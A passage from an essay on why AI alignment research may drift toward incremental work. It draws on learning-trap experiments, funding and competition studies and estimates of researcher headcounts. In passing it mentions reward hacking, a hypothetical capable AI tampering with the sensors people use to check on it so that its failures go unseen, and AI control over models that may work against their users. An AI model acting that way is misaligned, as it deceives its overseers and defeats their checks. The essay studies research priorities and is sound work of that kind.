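Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems, at roughly the level of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a mostly separate community. Reviewers disagree sharply about this proposal. One, who rated the essay unhelpful on balance, objects that Wentworth gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. When the essay came out, the same reviewer argued that skilled people respond to bad incentives as much as anyone else, so it would be better to fix the incentives, for instance by paying more to researchers whose results are hard for outsiders to appreciate. That seems right if selection is the main cause, because a brilliant physicist with nothing to show after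 two years would lose her grant just as Alice did.

### People stop trying what disappointed them

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains why learning from experience tends to favour familiar work. It contrasts exploration, such as searching, experimenting and taking risks, with exploitation, such as refining and carrying out what one already does. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, and it is easier to tell which action caused them. Organisations therefore learn to exploit faster than they learn to explore.

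Skill then makes the difference larger. Suppose a team's output is an agenda's potential multiplied by the team's skill at it. The team is at 60 percent of full skill on an agenda with a potential of 10, and at 20 percent on one with a potential of 20. It can produce 6 on the first and 4 on the second, so it chooses the first. Practice raises its skill there to 80 percent, so it can now produce 8 on the first and still only 4 on the second. With equal practice on the second, it could have produced 16. Each time, the team chose the agenda that would produce more on the next project, but those choices kept it on the agenda with less potential.

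March also simulated 50 people who learn from an organisation's shared beliefs while the organisation learns from whichever members know more than it does. The organisation ended up knowing most when it learned quickly from its members and they adopted its views slowly. When members conformed quickly, they were better informed at first, but the organisation then had nobody left to learn from. This resembles what Zollman found about networks, and it suggests that the alignment field may learn less from newcomers who adopt its opinions in their first month.

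Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how repeating what worked leads to a bias against risky and novel options. They called it the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards "would never jump even on a cold stove" (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Someone who underestimates an option stops choosing it and so doesn't discover the mistake, as they would if they had overestimated it and kept choosing it.

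Suppose each attempt at a transformative agenda has a 10 percent chance of producing 10 units of value and otherwise produces nothing, while each attempt at an incremental agenda always produces 0.8. The transformative agenda is better on average, at 1 unit per attempt. But 59 percent (0.9⁵) of the people who try it five times get nothing. If they judge by their own experience, they conclude that it is worthless, return to the incremental agenda and never learn otherwise. The others have had at least one success and continue. If they drop the agenda whenever its average so far falls below 0.8, about 86 percent of everyone who starts, including the first 59 percent, will eventually abandon the better option.

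Sharing results helps a great deal in this example. If five people pool their 25 attempts, the chance that they have seen no successes falls from 59 to 7 percent. But sharing helps less when success is rarer. An agenda that yields 1,000 with a 0.1 percent chance has the same average, yet 100 people making five attempts each would still see no successes 61 percent of the time. A general theory of alignment is an even more extreme case, because somebody has to find it only once and nobody will ever observe its average. The hot stove model therefore fits projects within an agenda better than it fits the agenda as a whole. People have to judge the agendas least likely to succeed by argument, since there won't be a record of results.

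### What a careful reasoner would conclude

A researcher who reasoned as a Bayesian would make a smaller mistake. She would start with a prior, an estimate based on what she already knew, and change it only as much as the new evidence justified. Five failures are weak evidence in the example, since they are the most likely outcome even if the agenda is as good as its supporters think. Suppose her prior is equivalent to having seen one success in ten attempts. After five failures, she has the equivalent of one success in 15 attempts, so she estimates the average payoff at 0.67, while someone who counts only the five attempts estimates it at zero. She might still drop the agenda, because 0.67 is less than 0.8, but a little good news would lead her to resume it. If her prior is instead equivalent to three successes in 30 attempts, her estimate falls only to 0.86 and she continues.

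Careful reasoning doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose the quality of agendas varies as the weaker prior implies, and many Bayesians each pick an agenda and try it five times. About 64 percent see no success and lower their estimate to 0.67, while the rest end up with an average estimate of 1.6. The overall average is still exactly 1, so the group as a whole has no bias, but nearly two thirds of its members now think the incremental agenda is better and would win a vote to fund it.

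People don't have to abandon an option completely for the bias to appear. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers learners who merely test an option less after a bad start. Suppose an option's true average is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. If the first two results average 1, the ten later ones will typically dilute them to about 0.17. If they average −1, the single later one will typically leave the average at −0.67. More generally, if the learner starts with *k* trials and adds *h* after a good start or *l* after a bad one, the final average is too low by

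*σ*√*k*(*h* − *l*) / [√(2π)(*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)],

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the results. With a standard deviation of 1 this comes to 0.14, and with 5 it comes to 0.7.

Alignment seems closer to this case than to complete avoidance, since someone is always working on an unfashionable agenda. The formula implies that the bias is worst for work whose results vary most, which includes transformative agendas. The bias fades with enough trials, but a field with a few years left may not get them. Denrell also proves that most Bayesian learners in this situation end up with estimates below their prior average, at least when the results and the prior are both normally distributed.

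All of this depends on a sound prior. A drug company can look up how often similar drugs have worked, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence. An alignment researcher's prior therefore comes mostly from analogies and the opinions of people around her. If those people have been through the same disappointments, she inherits the bias.

### Experiments on learning traps

Psychologists have produced the hot stove effect in the laboratory. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls the result a learning trap, meaning a false belief that survives a lot of experience. Participants decided whether to approach bees, some of which brought a reward and others a loss, and they needed two features to tell them apart. When people saw the outcome only if they approached, fewer than a quarter learned the two-feature rule, and most settled on a simpler one that made them avoid some rewarding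 bees. Most of those who saw every outcome learned the two-feature rule.

The result seems reliable. *The limits of learning*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two successful ones. In one, the difference between the two kinds of feedback was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original, both medium-sized effects. *The role of attentional processes* describes two further experiments with 324 people, many of whom fell into the same kind of trap.

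Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, come closest to showing what causes this trap. They first reproduced it with 42 adults, who had to find out which blocks would set off a machine. Children aged four to seven then played the game and learned the rule better, because they kept trying blocks that the adults avoided. The children expected losses from those blocks, just as the adults did, but were more willing to risk them to find out. When the experimenters gave adults the kind of evidence that children usually collect, the adults learned as well as the children. So a field could escape such a trap without making everyone more exploratory, as long as a few people keep testing unpopular approaches and share what they find.

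This trap probably exists in research too, but its size there is unknown. The participants in these experiments played for minutes, for small stakes, and saw a clear gain or loss each time they took a risk, whereas an alignment researcher may wait years for a result and then argue about what it means. She can also read about attempts she didn't make, which the participants couldn't, although researchers publish failures much less often than successes. Reading about other people's choices can help too. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) reports experiments with 585 people in which following others led groups to take worthwhile risks more often, even though many members had individually learned to avoid them.

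### When a decent option stops the search

Streetlighting can happen even when everyone's beliefs are correct. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models perfectly rational researchers with accurate data. Suppose there are five researchers and five projects, and each project has a 70 percent chance of being worthless, a 20 percent chance of being worth 3 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 10. Each researcher chooses a project in each of two rounds, and everyone sees all the first-round results before the second round. Several researchers can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

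If nobody knows anything at the start, the researchers try all five projects and then move to the best. Each receives about 7 in total on average, and the group has a 41 percent chance of finding a project worth 10. If everyone instead knows at the start that one project is worth 3, choosing it twice guarantees a total of 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project first can expect only 5.3, because most of the benefit of a discovery would go to the other four. So all five choose the known project and never find a better one.

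The same thing happened in an online experiment, where telling players about a middling project lowered group payoffs by 5 percent and the chance of finding the best outcome by 56 percent. Telling them about a poor project made no significant difference. Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a promising but not outstanding gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where all the early candidates had been poor. A middling early discovery delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average.

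This may describe alignment better than any explanation based on bias. When a method works moderately well on current models, every researcher has a good reason to refine it and would be better off if somebody else looked for an alternative. Since they aren't making a mistake, paying them to look elsewhere would change more than telling them that they are streetlighting, which would change nothing. Competition for credit might also help, since the effect weakened when latecomers to a project earned less. Hopenhayn and Squintani blame competition for crowding, but newcomers in their model gain by taking rewards from others. Here, people crowd together because they can share in a discovery that someone else makes.

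### People come to value what they are good at

The evidence is weakest for the mechanism that would most directly distort beliefs about importance. The closest experiments are about sour grapes, the tendency to devalue what we can't get. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) reports six of them, which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran with 1,304 people. Most began with a practice test, after which the experimenters told randomly chosen participants that they had done badly. In the version described in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, they told half the participants that they were in the bottom 20 percent and the other half that they were in the top 20 percent. Everyone then predicted how they would feel about scoring in the top 10 percent on the real test.

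Participants who thought they had failed expected less happiness from success. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how well they would do in life. But when the experimenters told everyone they had earned a top score, both groups were equally happy. Since chance had decided who "failed", the lower predictions can't have reflected any real difference between the groups.

A researcher might dismiss a problem in the same way after failing to solve it. But the experiments measured how people expected to feel much more than what they judged important, and they made people feel personally inadequate. Failing at a problem that nobody has solved is less embarrassing. People with a strong drive to achieve were also the main exception to the effect, and research presumably attracts many of them.

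Effort can have the opposite effect from failure. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports an experiment in which about 35 people invented an advertising slogan and rated how happy they would be if it won a contest. Those who had to put in more effort gave an average rating of 6.3, compared with 4.8 for the others. Effort accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in the ratings, a large effect but an uncertain one with so few people. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* found something similar in roughly 120 British and Indian children, who valued a toy monster more after building it but did not come to value an identical one they hadn't built more highly. The effect accounted for 19 percent of the variation left after other factors.

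If researchers resemble these participants, someone who has spent ten years without results on a theory of agents may value the theory more because of the effort. The psychology therefore doesn't predict a general drift towards incremental work. Failure might lower researchers' opinion of transformative agendas, but years of effort might also raise it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether they keep working on the agenda.

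Cognitive dissonance theory, which psychologists most often use to explain these effects, has also done badly in a recent test. The theory holds that people change their attitudes to fit what they have freely chosen to do. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) discuss a test by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, in which some people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Contrary to the theory, whether they felt free to refuse made no significant difference to their later attitudes. Most of the earlier studies had only ten to thirty people in each group. The result doesn't refute the theory, as Sleegers and colleagues stress, but it is a reason to be careful with claims based on small experiments from the same period.

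In that test, people who wrote against their own opinion moved towards the position they had argued for, whether or not they felt they had a choice. This finding does seem relevant to researchers, who argue for the importance of their work in every paper and grant application. If writing one essay can shift an attitude, writing dozens of introductions might too, for theorists and experimenters alike.

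Wentworth's third imaginary researcher, Carol, also studies eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nobody would see the failure. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without reliable sensors, but she sees no way to start, flinches and goes back to something easier. She finds a reason for this only afterwards, such as that an easier version will still help a little or that future AIs can do the rest. Wentworth thinks she most likely won't think about it again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

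Many researchers will recognise the experience, but it is very hard to test as an explanation of a whole field. Wentworth says that if someone argues Carol out of one rationalisation she will find another, so nothing she could say would count in her favour. A researcher who had thought carefully and chosen the easier problem for good reasons would say the same things. Mathematicians and engineers normally approach a problem that is too hard for them by solving a simplified version first. A better test would be whether Carol ever returns to the full problem after solving the easy one.

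### When it makes sense to follow the feedback

The critical reviewer of Wentworth's essay thinks much of what the essay calls streetlighting is just correct prioritisation by tractability. The formula for the value of one more researcher partly supports this, but it also includes importance. Someone accused of streetlighting can fairly reply that their problem is tractable, but they should also be able to say roughly what solving it would be worth.

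Another reply, from the AI researcher Leo Gao, is that most work in most fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Many unimportant alignment papers therefore don't show that the field is failing. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular and attracts imitators, not about the average. Gao responded that popularity had also been a bad guide in AI research itself, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how models improve with size. This is a better argument that the field can make progress than that it judges work well. If good work can succeed while most people ignore it, a funder should worry less about what is fashionable and more about whether people doing unfashionable work can earn a living.

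Gao also used the history of AI to argue that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like progress at the time. For years, critics said that neural networks only matched patterns and that making them bigger had nothing to do with real understanding. Their doubts were reasonable, but researchers who tackled "real" intelligence more directly achieved less. Incremental alignment work might also turn out to be more useful than it looks now. But AI researchers could try again after each failure and could see whether their systems were improving. Alignment researchers can see whether today's models behave better, which may or may not be what matters for a superintelligence.

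Wentworth proposed a test that helps settle such cases: whether a piece of work will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. A patch for one model's reward hacks would probably fail. A better understanding of why trained models behave unexpectedly in new situations might pass, even if each paper on the subject was incremental. Whether work passes is still a matter of opinion, and Wentworth and Gao got nearly opposite results when they applied the test to the same list of agendas.

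A more sympathetic reviewer of Wentworth's essay doubts that researchers need to aim at the hard problem at all, arguing that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. The reviewer thinks the field should try to understand AI scientifically, and that it can't know beforehand which discoveries will matter. By contrast, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind thinks there is too much curiosity-driven work in its own specialty.

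### Beliefs that nothing refutes

Feedback also helps people notice when they are wrong. A team that wrongly thinks its new grader will stop reward hacking can find out within weeks, while a theorist with an equally mistaken idea may keep it for a decade. Wentworth's critical reviewer suspected that clinging to failing approaches has done the field as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed out that theorists disagree widely about which problems are the hard core of alignment. They can't all be right, so many people who insist on working only on the core problem have probably misidentified it.

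Slow feedback can also produce bias. Suppose an agenda has a 2 percent chance of success, and 100 researchers' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 4 percent. Their estimates are right on average, but only the ten most optimistic researchers join, and their average estimate is 3.8 percent. If the agenda is incremental, results would soon correct them, but if it is transformative, they may keep overestimating its chances for the rest of their careers. Others may defer to them because they are the acknowledged experts.

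Together with the hot stove effect, this suggests that critics of transformative agendas are too pessimistic and supporters are too optimistic. People who tried an agenda and left have mostly seen it fail, while those who stay were unusually hopeful to begin with and nothing has happened to change their minds. A funder who wants a fair estimate should ask both groups and give extra weight to anyone who wrote down in advance what would make them give up.

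Transformative researchers can also favor problems that are easier to make progress on over those that matter more. The same reviewer tentatively believes that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought around 2012 that several problems needed solving, and concentrated on decision theory partly because it was the easiest to hire for. Work on decision theory gives researchers almost no feedback about whether it will help align real systems, but they can prove theorems that colleagues can check, which is enough to sustain a career. Even a field that funded only transformative work could therefore still choose the projects that are easiest to publish.

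### Problems that company leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, argues that visible progress may do harm even if researchers judge it correctly. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Company leaders are unlikely to release a system, and policymakers are unlikely to allow its release, while a legible problem remains unsolved. Solving the problem therefore brings advanced AI sooner and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems, which won't stop anyone from releasing it. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value.

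Whether solving a legible problem raises or lowers risk depends on whether companies would delay release until it was solved. Suppose that if they would, solving it brings release forward by a year and raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because illegible problems have had less attention. If they would release the system anyway, solving the problem lowers the risk by 3 points. The work then does harm on balance only if the chance that companies would wait is above 60 percent. People who expect companies to release regardless are often the most worried about AI, but they have the least reason to worry about Dai's argument.

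Dai also considers an objection that he traces to Paul Christiano. Researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can make progress on aligning much more capable ones, in which case the legible work is a step towards solving the illegible problem. Dai would want to know how strong that dependence is, and whether somebody could work on even less legible problems instead.

Dai accepts that few problems are entirely legible or illegible, and that a problem can move from one group to the other. He thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then hold back until someone solved it. This work can be quite incremental. Within months, a team could build a small, convincing demonstration of a failure nobody had taken seriously, and it would know at once whether the demonstration had worked by seeing whether anyone changed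 their plans.

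## Evidence from other sciences: funding, competition and the cost of switching

Models and short games offer some evidence of how researchers respond to risk, but nobody in them loses a grant or a job when a gamble fails. Economists and sociologists have also studied working scientists, who do face those risks. Most of this evidence comes from the life sciences, where large databases record each paper's topic, its citation count and often its funder. Citations are a poor guide to whether a finding is true or useful, but few other measures cover millions of papers.

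### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on Capecchi's earlier work. They advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put most of the effort into it anyway, had strong results within four years, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for techniques that grew out of it.

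Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and then test whether the terms of a grant affect how often scientists take such gambles. They compare standard NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, usually for three to five years, and reviewers often want to see preliminary results first. HHMI funds the scientist and lets them change direction. It appoints most investigators for five years and usually renews them at least once. It is lenient about early failure. At the first review, 15.5 percent of investigators lost their funding, and their achievements made no clear difference to who lost it. At the second, 28.3 percent lost it, and achievement did affect the outcome.

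Azoulay and colleagues studied 69 of the 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 348 of 393 early-career prize winners in the same fields who depended on other grants, mostly from NIH. They left out people with no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. HHMI funding was associated with 39 percent more papers and almost twice as many papers among the 1 percent most cited. It was also associated with 35 percent more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

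The rise in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks, because someone who publishes 39 percent more papers should produce about 39 percent more flops without taking extra risks. This comparison is rough, since the increases in papers and flops come from different calculations. The near-doubling of top papers is harder to explain by higher output alone, and so is the change in what the HHMI scientists worked on. They used newer keywords than the prize winners did and repeated fewer of their own earlier ones. The true rise in failures could be larger, because projects that failed without producing a paper don't appear in the data.

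The two groups' results were much the same for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who had reviewed the programme after three years would have seen no benefit and might have closed it. The delay is also a reason to doubt that similar funding for alignment would help in time if the decisive systems arrive within four years, although experiments on AI models are often quicker than experiments on mice.

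The study's main weakness is that HHMI chose its scientists instead of drawing them at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded ones. Even if the programme caused the improvement, nobody can tell from this comparison whether the longer funding term, the freedom to change direction or the better feedback mattered most.

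Some separate evidence suggests that ordinary grant review discourages novelty. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) describes an experiment in which scientists judged randomly assigned research ideas and gave lower marks to the more novel ones. They were also harder on ideas close to their own expertise, presumably because they could see more of the problems. But replacing expert reviewers with outsiders might lead to worse decisions. Myers also cites a study of NIH panels which found that reviewers favoured their own fields, but that their better knowledge of those fields usually outweighed the bias. An alignment funder could keep the experts and let any one of them approve a risky proposal, instead of requiring majority support.

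### How often scientists take risks, and whether it pays

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used almost 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of the chemicals that biomedical scientists study, linking two chemicals whenever a paper mentioned both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in newly published papers repeated known ones. Another 12.4 percent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even though the ratio of untested to known links rose from 22 to 188.

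Papers that reported something new received more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more. Foster and colleagues calculated how likely a risky project would have to be to reach publication, relative to a repeat project, for both to earn the same number of citations on average.

| Kind of project | Average citations if published | Chance of publication needed, relative to a repeat project |
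|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| A new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| A new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

A project on a new chemical would earn 23 percent fewer citations on average than a repeat project if it were only half as likely to be published. Foster and colleagues think risky projects probably do fall short of the required rates, so a scientist who wants citations should choose safer projects. This is an educated guess, because they had no data on failed projects, which rarely produce a paper. For the same reason, scientists may attempt new links more often than the published rate of 14.2 percent.

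Winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than other scientists, so the hope of a prize may explain why anyone takes the risk. This evidence, too, leaves out the people who took the same risks and won nothing.

Even a scientist who judges the odds correctly may take fewer risks than is best for society. A published paper on a new chemical earns about 1.5 times as many citations as a repeat paper. Suppose it is also worth five times as much to society, but the project behind it is half as likely to succeed. Society should then prefer the risky project by 2.5 to 1, while a scientist who wants citations should prefer the safe one.

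In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues compared how quickly different research strategies would have discovered links between molecules. According to Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, they used papers from 1976 to 2010 and counted how many experiments each strategy would have needed to find a given share of the links known today. Real scientists concentrated on molecules that were already well studied, and did so more as time went on. The most efficient strategies took more risks as the field matured, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Publishing failed experiments also made discovery faster, because fewer people repeated them.

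The measure of efficiency is the weak point. The network contains only links that somebody found, mostly by searching cautiously, so a strategy gets no credit for discoveries that everyone missed. The measure also counts every link equally. Ball points out that a scientist can learn something very useful, such as how a known drug works, without adding a link. The total number of links matters much less in a field that needs one large advance.

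The pattern seems to extend beyond the papers in that network. *The clinical trials puzzle* finds that drug developers keep returning to proteins others have already tested, and estimates that this leads them to try only about 21 new ones a year. AI may be strengthening the tendency, since FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study of 41 million papers, which found that AI tools favoured established fields.

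Cautious search worked better in young fields, where many of the nearby experiments still succeed. Alignment is young, so this evidence is more favorable to incremental work in alignment than in biochemistry. But starting cautiously and becoming more adventurous later takes time, which is a problem for long serial projects if the deadline may be close.

### Competition makes important work worse

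Economic models predict that competing researchers will crowd into the most attractive problems. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that this also affects the quality of the research. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. It suits the question unusually well because each structure has objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the experiment resolved. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by using what scientists knew about it in advance to predict how many citations its structure would receive.

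Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to race each other on the more promising proteins. Scientists finished these proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists who fear losing the race and publish before the work is as good as it could be.

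Another possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which the US government pays to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the result, quality should fall with potential just as steeply for these groups, but it fell less. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers randomly chosen to be told that a project was very competitive also said they would work faster and do fewer checks. The survey covers only intentions, and the measured fall in quality comes from one field, but the evidence for a causal effect is stronger here than in most research on scientists' choices.

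Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for uncertainty about the cost of each repeat. Alignment researchers might not get this second chance, because a company could adopt and rely on a rushed safeguard before anyone had done the careful version. Alignment also has no equivalent of the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank, so rushed work would be harder to notice.

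As a remedy modelled on the structural genomics groups, a funder could pay a team to test popular alignment methods thoroughly, and judge it by how many methods it covers and how well, without requiring publications. The team would have no reason to hurry, and its work would be most useful on the problems that attract the most competition.

### What it costs to change topic

Announcing that an agenda is neglected is not enough to move researchers to it. According to Myers, causal studies of how policy changes the direction of research are uncommon, because it is rarely clear what scientists would have done otherwise. One exception is a study of embryonic stem cell research. After the US government restricted funding for this research in 2001, American scientists' published output on it fell 30 to 40 percent behind that of foreign scientists. They later caught up, largely by working with colleagues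 abroad. The comparison across countries makes this fairly good evidence that money affects what scientists study. But it measures the effect of taking money away from a topic, and attracting people to a new one could cost more or less than that suggests.

New money can also go into higher pay instead of more research. Myers cites an estimate that when the US government increased its research spending by 10 percent, wages rose by 4 to 5 percent for scientists in the fields it targeted. A later study with better data on academic salaries didn't find this effect. Such an effect still seems plausible in alignment theory, where few people have the right training and a new funder might mostly compete with existing ones to hire them.

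Scientists who switch tend to do less successful work at first. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. According to Nature Asia's summary, the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the harder they found it to publish, the fewer citations they received, and the less likely they were to produce a paper in the top 5 percent. Patents showed the same pattern.

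These comparisons are between people who chose to move and people who chose to stay, and some of those who moved may have done so because their old work was going badly. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer praised the data but thought the research included too little about the benefits of moving. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. A newcomer's paper that few people cite at first could still open up a topic for others.

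The penalty begins as early as doctoral admissions. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that a change of discipline of average size lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a base of 15.0 percent. This effect is small compared with everything else that affects an application, and applicants who switch may differ in ways the data don't capture. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although on the study's main measure this could have been chance. If the benefit is real, established theorists could help newcomers just by getting to know their work and vouching for them.

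A switching penalty doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people should switch. Suppose all 100 researchers in the original worked example based on Kitcher's model start on the incremental agenda. If moving didn't reduce their productivity, 41 should move, and the field's chance of success would rise from 50 to 65 percent. If everyone who moved lost half their productivity, the best number would be about 45, and the chance of success would still reach 60 percent. Slightly more people should move in this case because, as before, an agenda that fills up more slowly can use more of them. Only a very large penalty would remove most of the benefit. If movers kept just a tenth of their productivity, about 32 should still move, but the chance of success would rise by little more than one percentage point.

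### Research in a crisis

The response to COVID-19 is the clearest recent case of a science changing direction under a deadline. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, studied 3.6 million papers from 2019 and 2020. They sorted medical topics by how often their papers also mentioned COVID-19, and compared output before and after January 2020. Output rose 6.5-fold on the most closely related topics and fell by 10 to 12 percent on unrelated topics, where publications from clinical trials fell by 24 percent.

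Riccaboni and Verginer credit this rapid mobilisation with producing vaccines in record time, which was an enormous gain. But we can't tell from counts of papers how many of the extra researchers were needed to develop the vaccines. Much of the other work achieved less. In one week of April 2020, scientists registered 179 new trials of ways to treat or prevent COVID-19, yet a year later only a few of that spring's trials had produced publishable results.

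The losses are also hard to attribute to researchers changing topic, because hospitals restricted researchers' access and some trials would have stopped anyway. The shift looks larger than it was because journals rushed COVID-19 papers into print, and the data stop at the end of 2020. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, a later survey of about 800 early-career researchers, found that 23 percent said they had switched to pandemic research and 72 percent said they had not.

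*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warned at the time that many of these authors may have lacked the right background and that hasty research might not be valid. The research on pivots partly supports this concern. COVID-19 papers generally had a high impact because people wanted information, but the impact was lower the further their authors had moved from their old field. A crisis seems to make switching more valuable without removing the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar field.

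A surge like this would displace a much larger share of other work in a small field. Biomedicine is so large that a 6.5-fold rise in one area reduced output elsewhere by only about a tenth. Suppose that 10 out of 100 alignment researchers work on a certain kind of failure, and a frightening incident makes it urgent. If their number rose 6.5-fold without any new recruits, 55 of the other 90 would have to switch to it, and work on everything else would fall by 61 percent. A long-running theoretical project with three people could easily disappear. Funders who want it to survive would need to commit the money before an incident creates more urgent uses for it.

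The response to COVID-19 also shows the value of flexible money. The number of papers on closely related topics that listed a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled, although nobody could have awarded those grants for pandemic research. Scientists responded quickly because they could spend existing money on a new problem. Grants that support a person or a broad purpose would give alignment researchers the same freedom, but would also make it easier to abandon a long project. A funder may therefore want to give flexible grants to most people and firm commitments to a few teams whose work can't survive an interruption.

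### Using this evidence in alignment

Alignment funders can't copy HHMI exactly, because it appointed people who had already published important work of their own. Few people have a comparable record in transformative alignment research, so a funder would have to rely more on judgement. That makes a long commitment riskier, since more of the money will go to people who turn out to be unsuited to the work. HHMI's combination of a lenient first review and a stricter second one would limit the loss. Its ten-year schedule would be too slow for a field that may have much less time, but a funder could hold the two reviews after two and four years.

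An experiment is unlikely to show whether such a programme produces more breakthroughs in alignment. Suppose long grants double a researcher's chance of a major advance, from 5 to 10 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 435 people on long grants and 435 on ordinary ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would also need judges who agreed on what counted as a major advance. Citations wouldn't settle that, because they mainly reflect what is popular when most people in a field work on popular agendas.

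A funder could much more easily find out whether long grants change what people try. Azoulay and colleagues detected a change in keywords with only 69 HHMI scientists, and comparing keywords doesn't require anyone to judge the results. An alignment funder could ask applicants to state what they would work on with a one-year grant and with a four-year grant, assign the length by lottery among the good proposals, and check after a year what each person was doing. If both groups were working on the same things, the longer grants would not be leading to more exploration, and the funder could stop paying for them without waiting to see whether they produced breakthroughs.

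## How alignment researchers are divided today

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so the field's current split can only be estimated. The most detailed estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. It covers about 70 agendas and, for most of them, gives a guess at the number of full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one.

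The team collected more than 3,000 links, mostly to work published in the year to 30 November 2025. It searched for papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", followed about 120 known researchers, and went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where much of the field publishes. A language model did a first sort, then people checked the results and kept about 800 links. The team also asked 50 researchers to review the parts they knew best.

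Arb Research calls the review shallow because the team spent only about two hours on each entry and specialises in almost none of the subjects. Arb explains in some detail how it found papers, but not how it arrived at the headcounts. Some of the ranges are very wide. For example, it estimates that 5 to 50 people work on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users.

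### Sorting the agendas

The review gives headcounts for 64 agendas but doesn't label them incremental or transformative. Its own headings offer a rough way to sort them:

- Transformative: everything under "theory" or "safety by construction". This includes theories of how agents form concepts and attempts to build AI whose outputs come with a mathematical guarantee.
- Incremental: everything under "black-box safety" (work on what current models do) and "evals" (tests of what models can or will do), plus interpretability with a definite use, such as lie detectors. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.
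- Unclear: the rest of interpretability, attempts to have AI supervise other AI, and work on groups of AIs or on whose values AI should follow.

Adding up the estimates, and counting "100+" as 100 and ">500" as 500, gives these totals.

| Kind of work | Low estimate | High estimate | Share at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 1,322 | 2,505 | 76% |
| Unclear | 294 | 679 | 19% |
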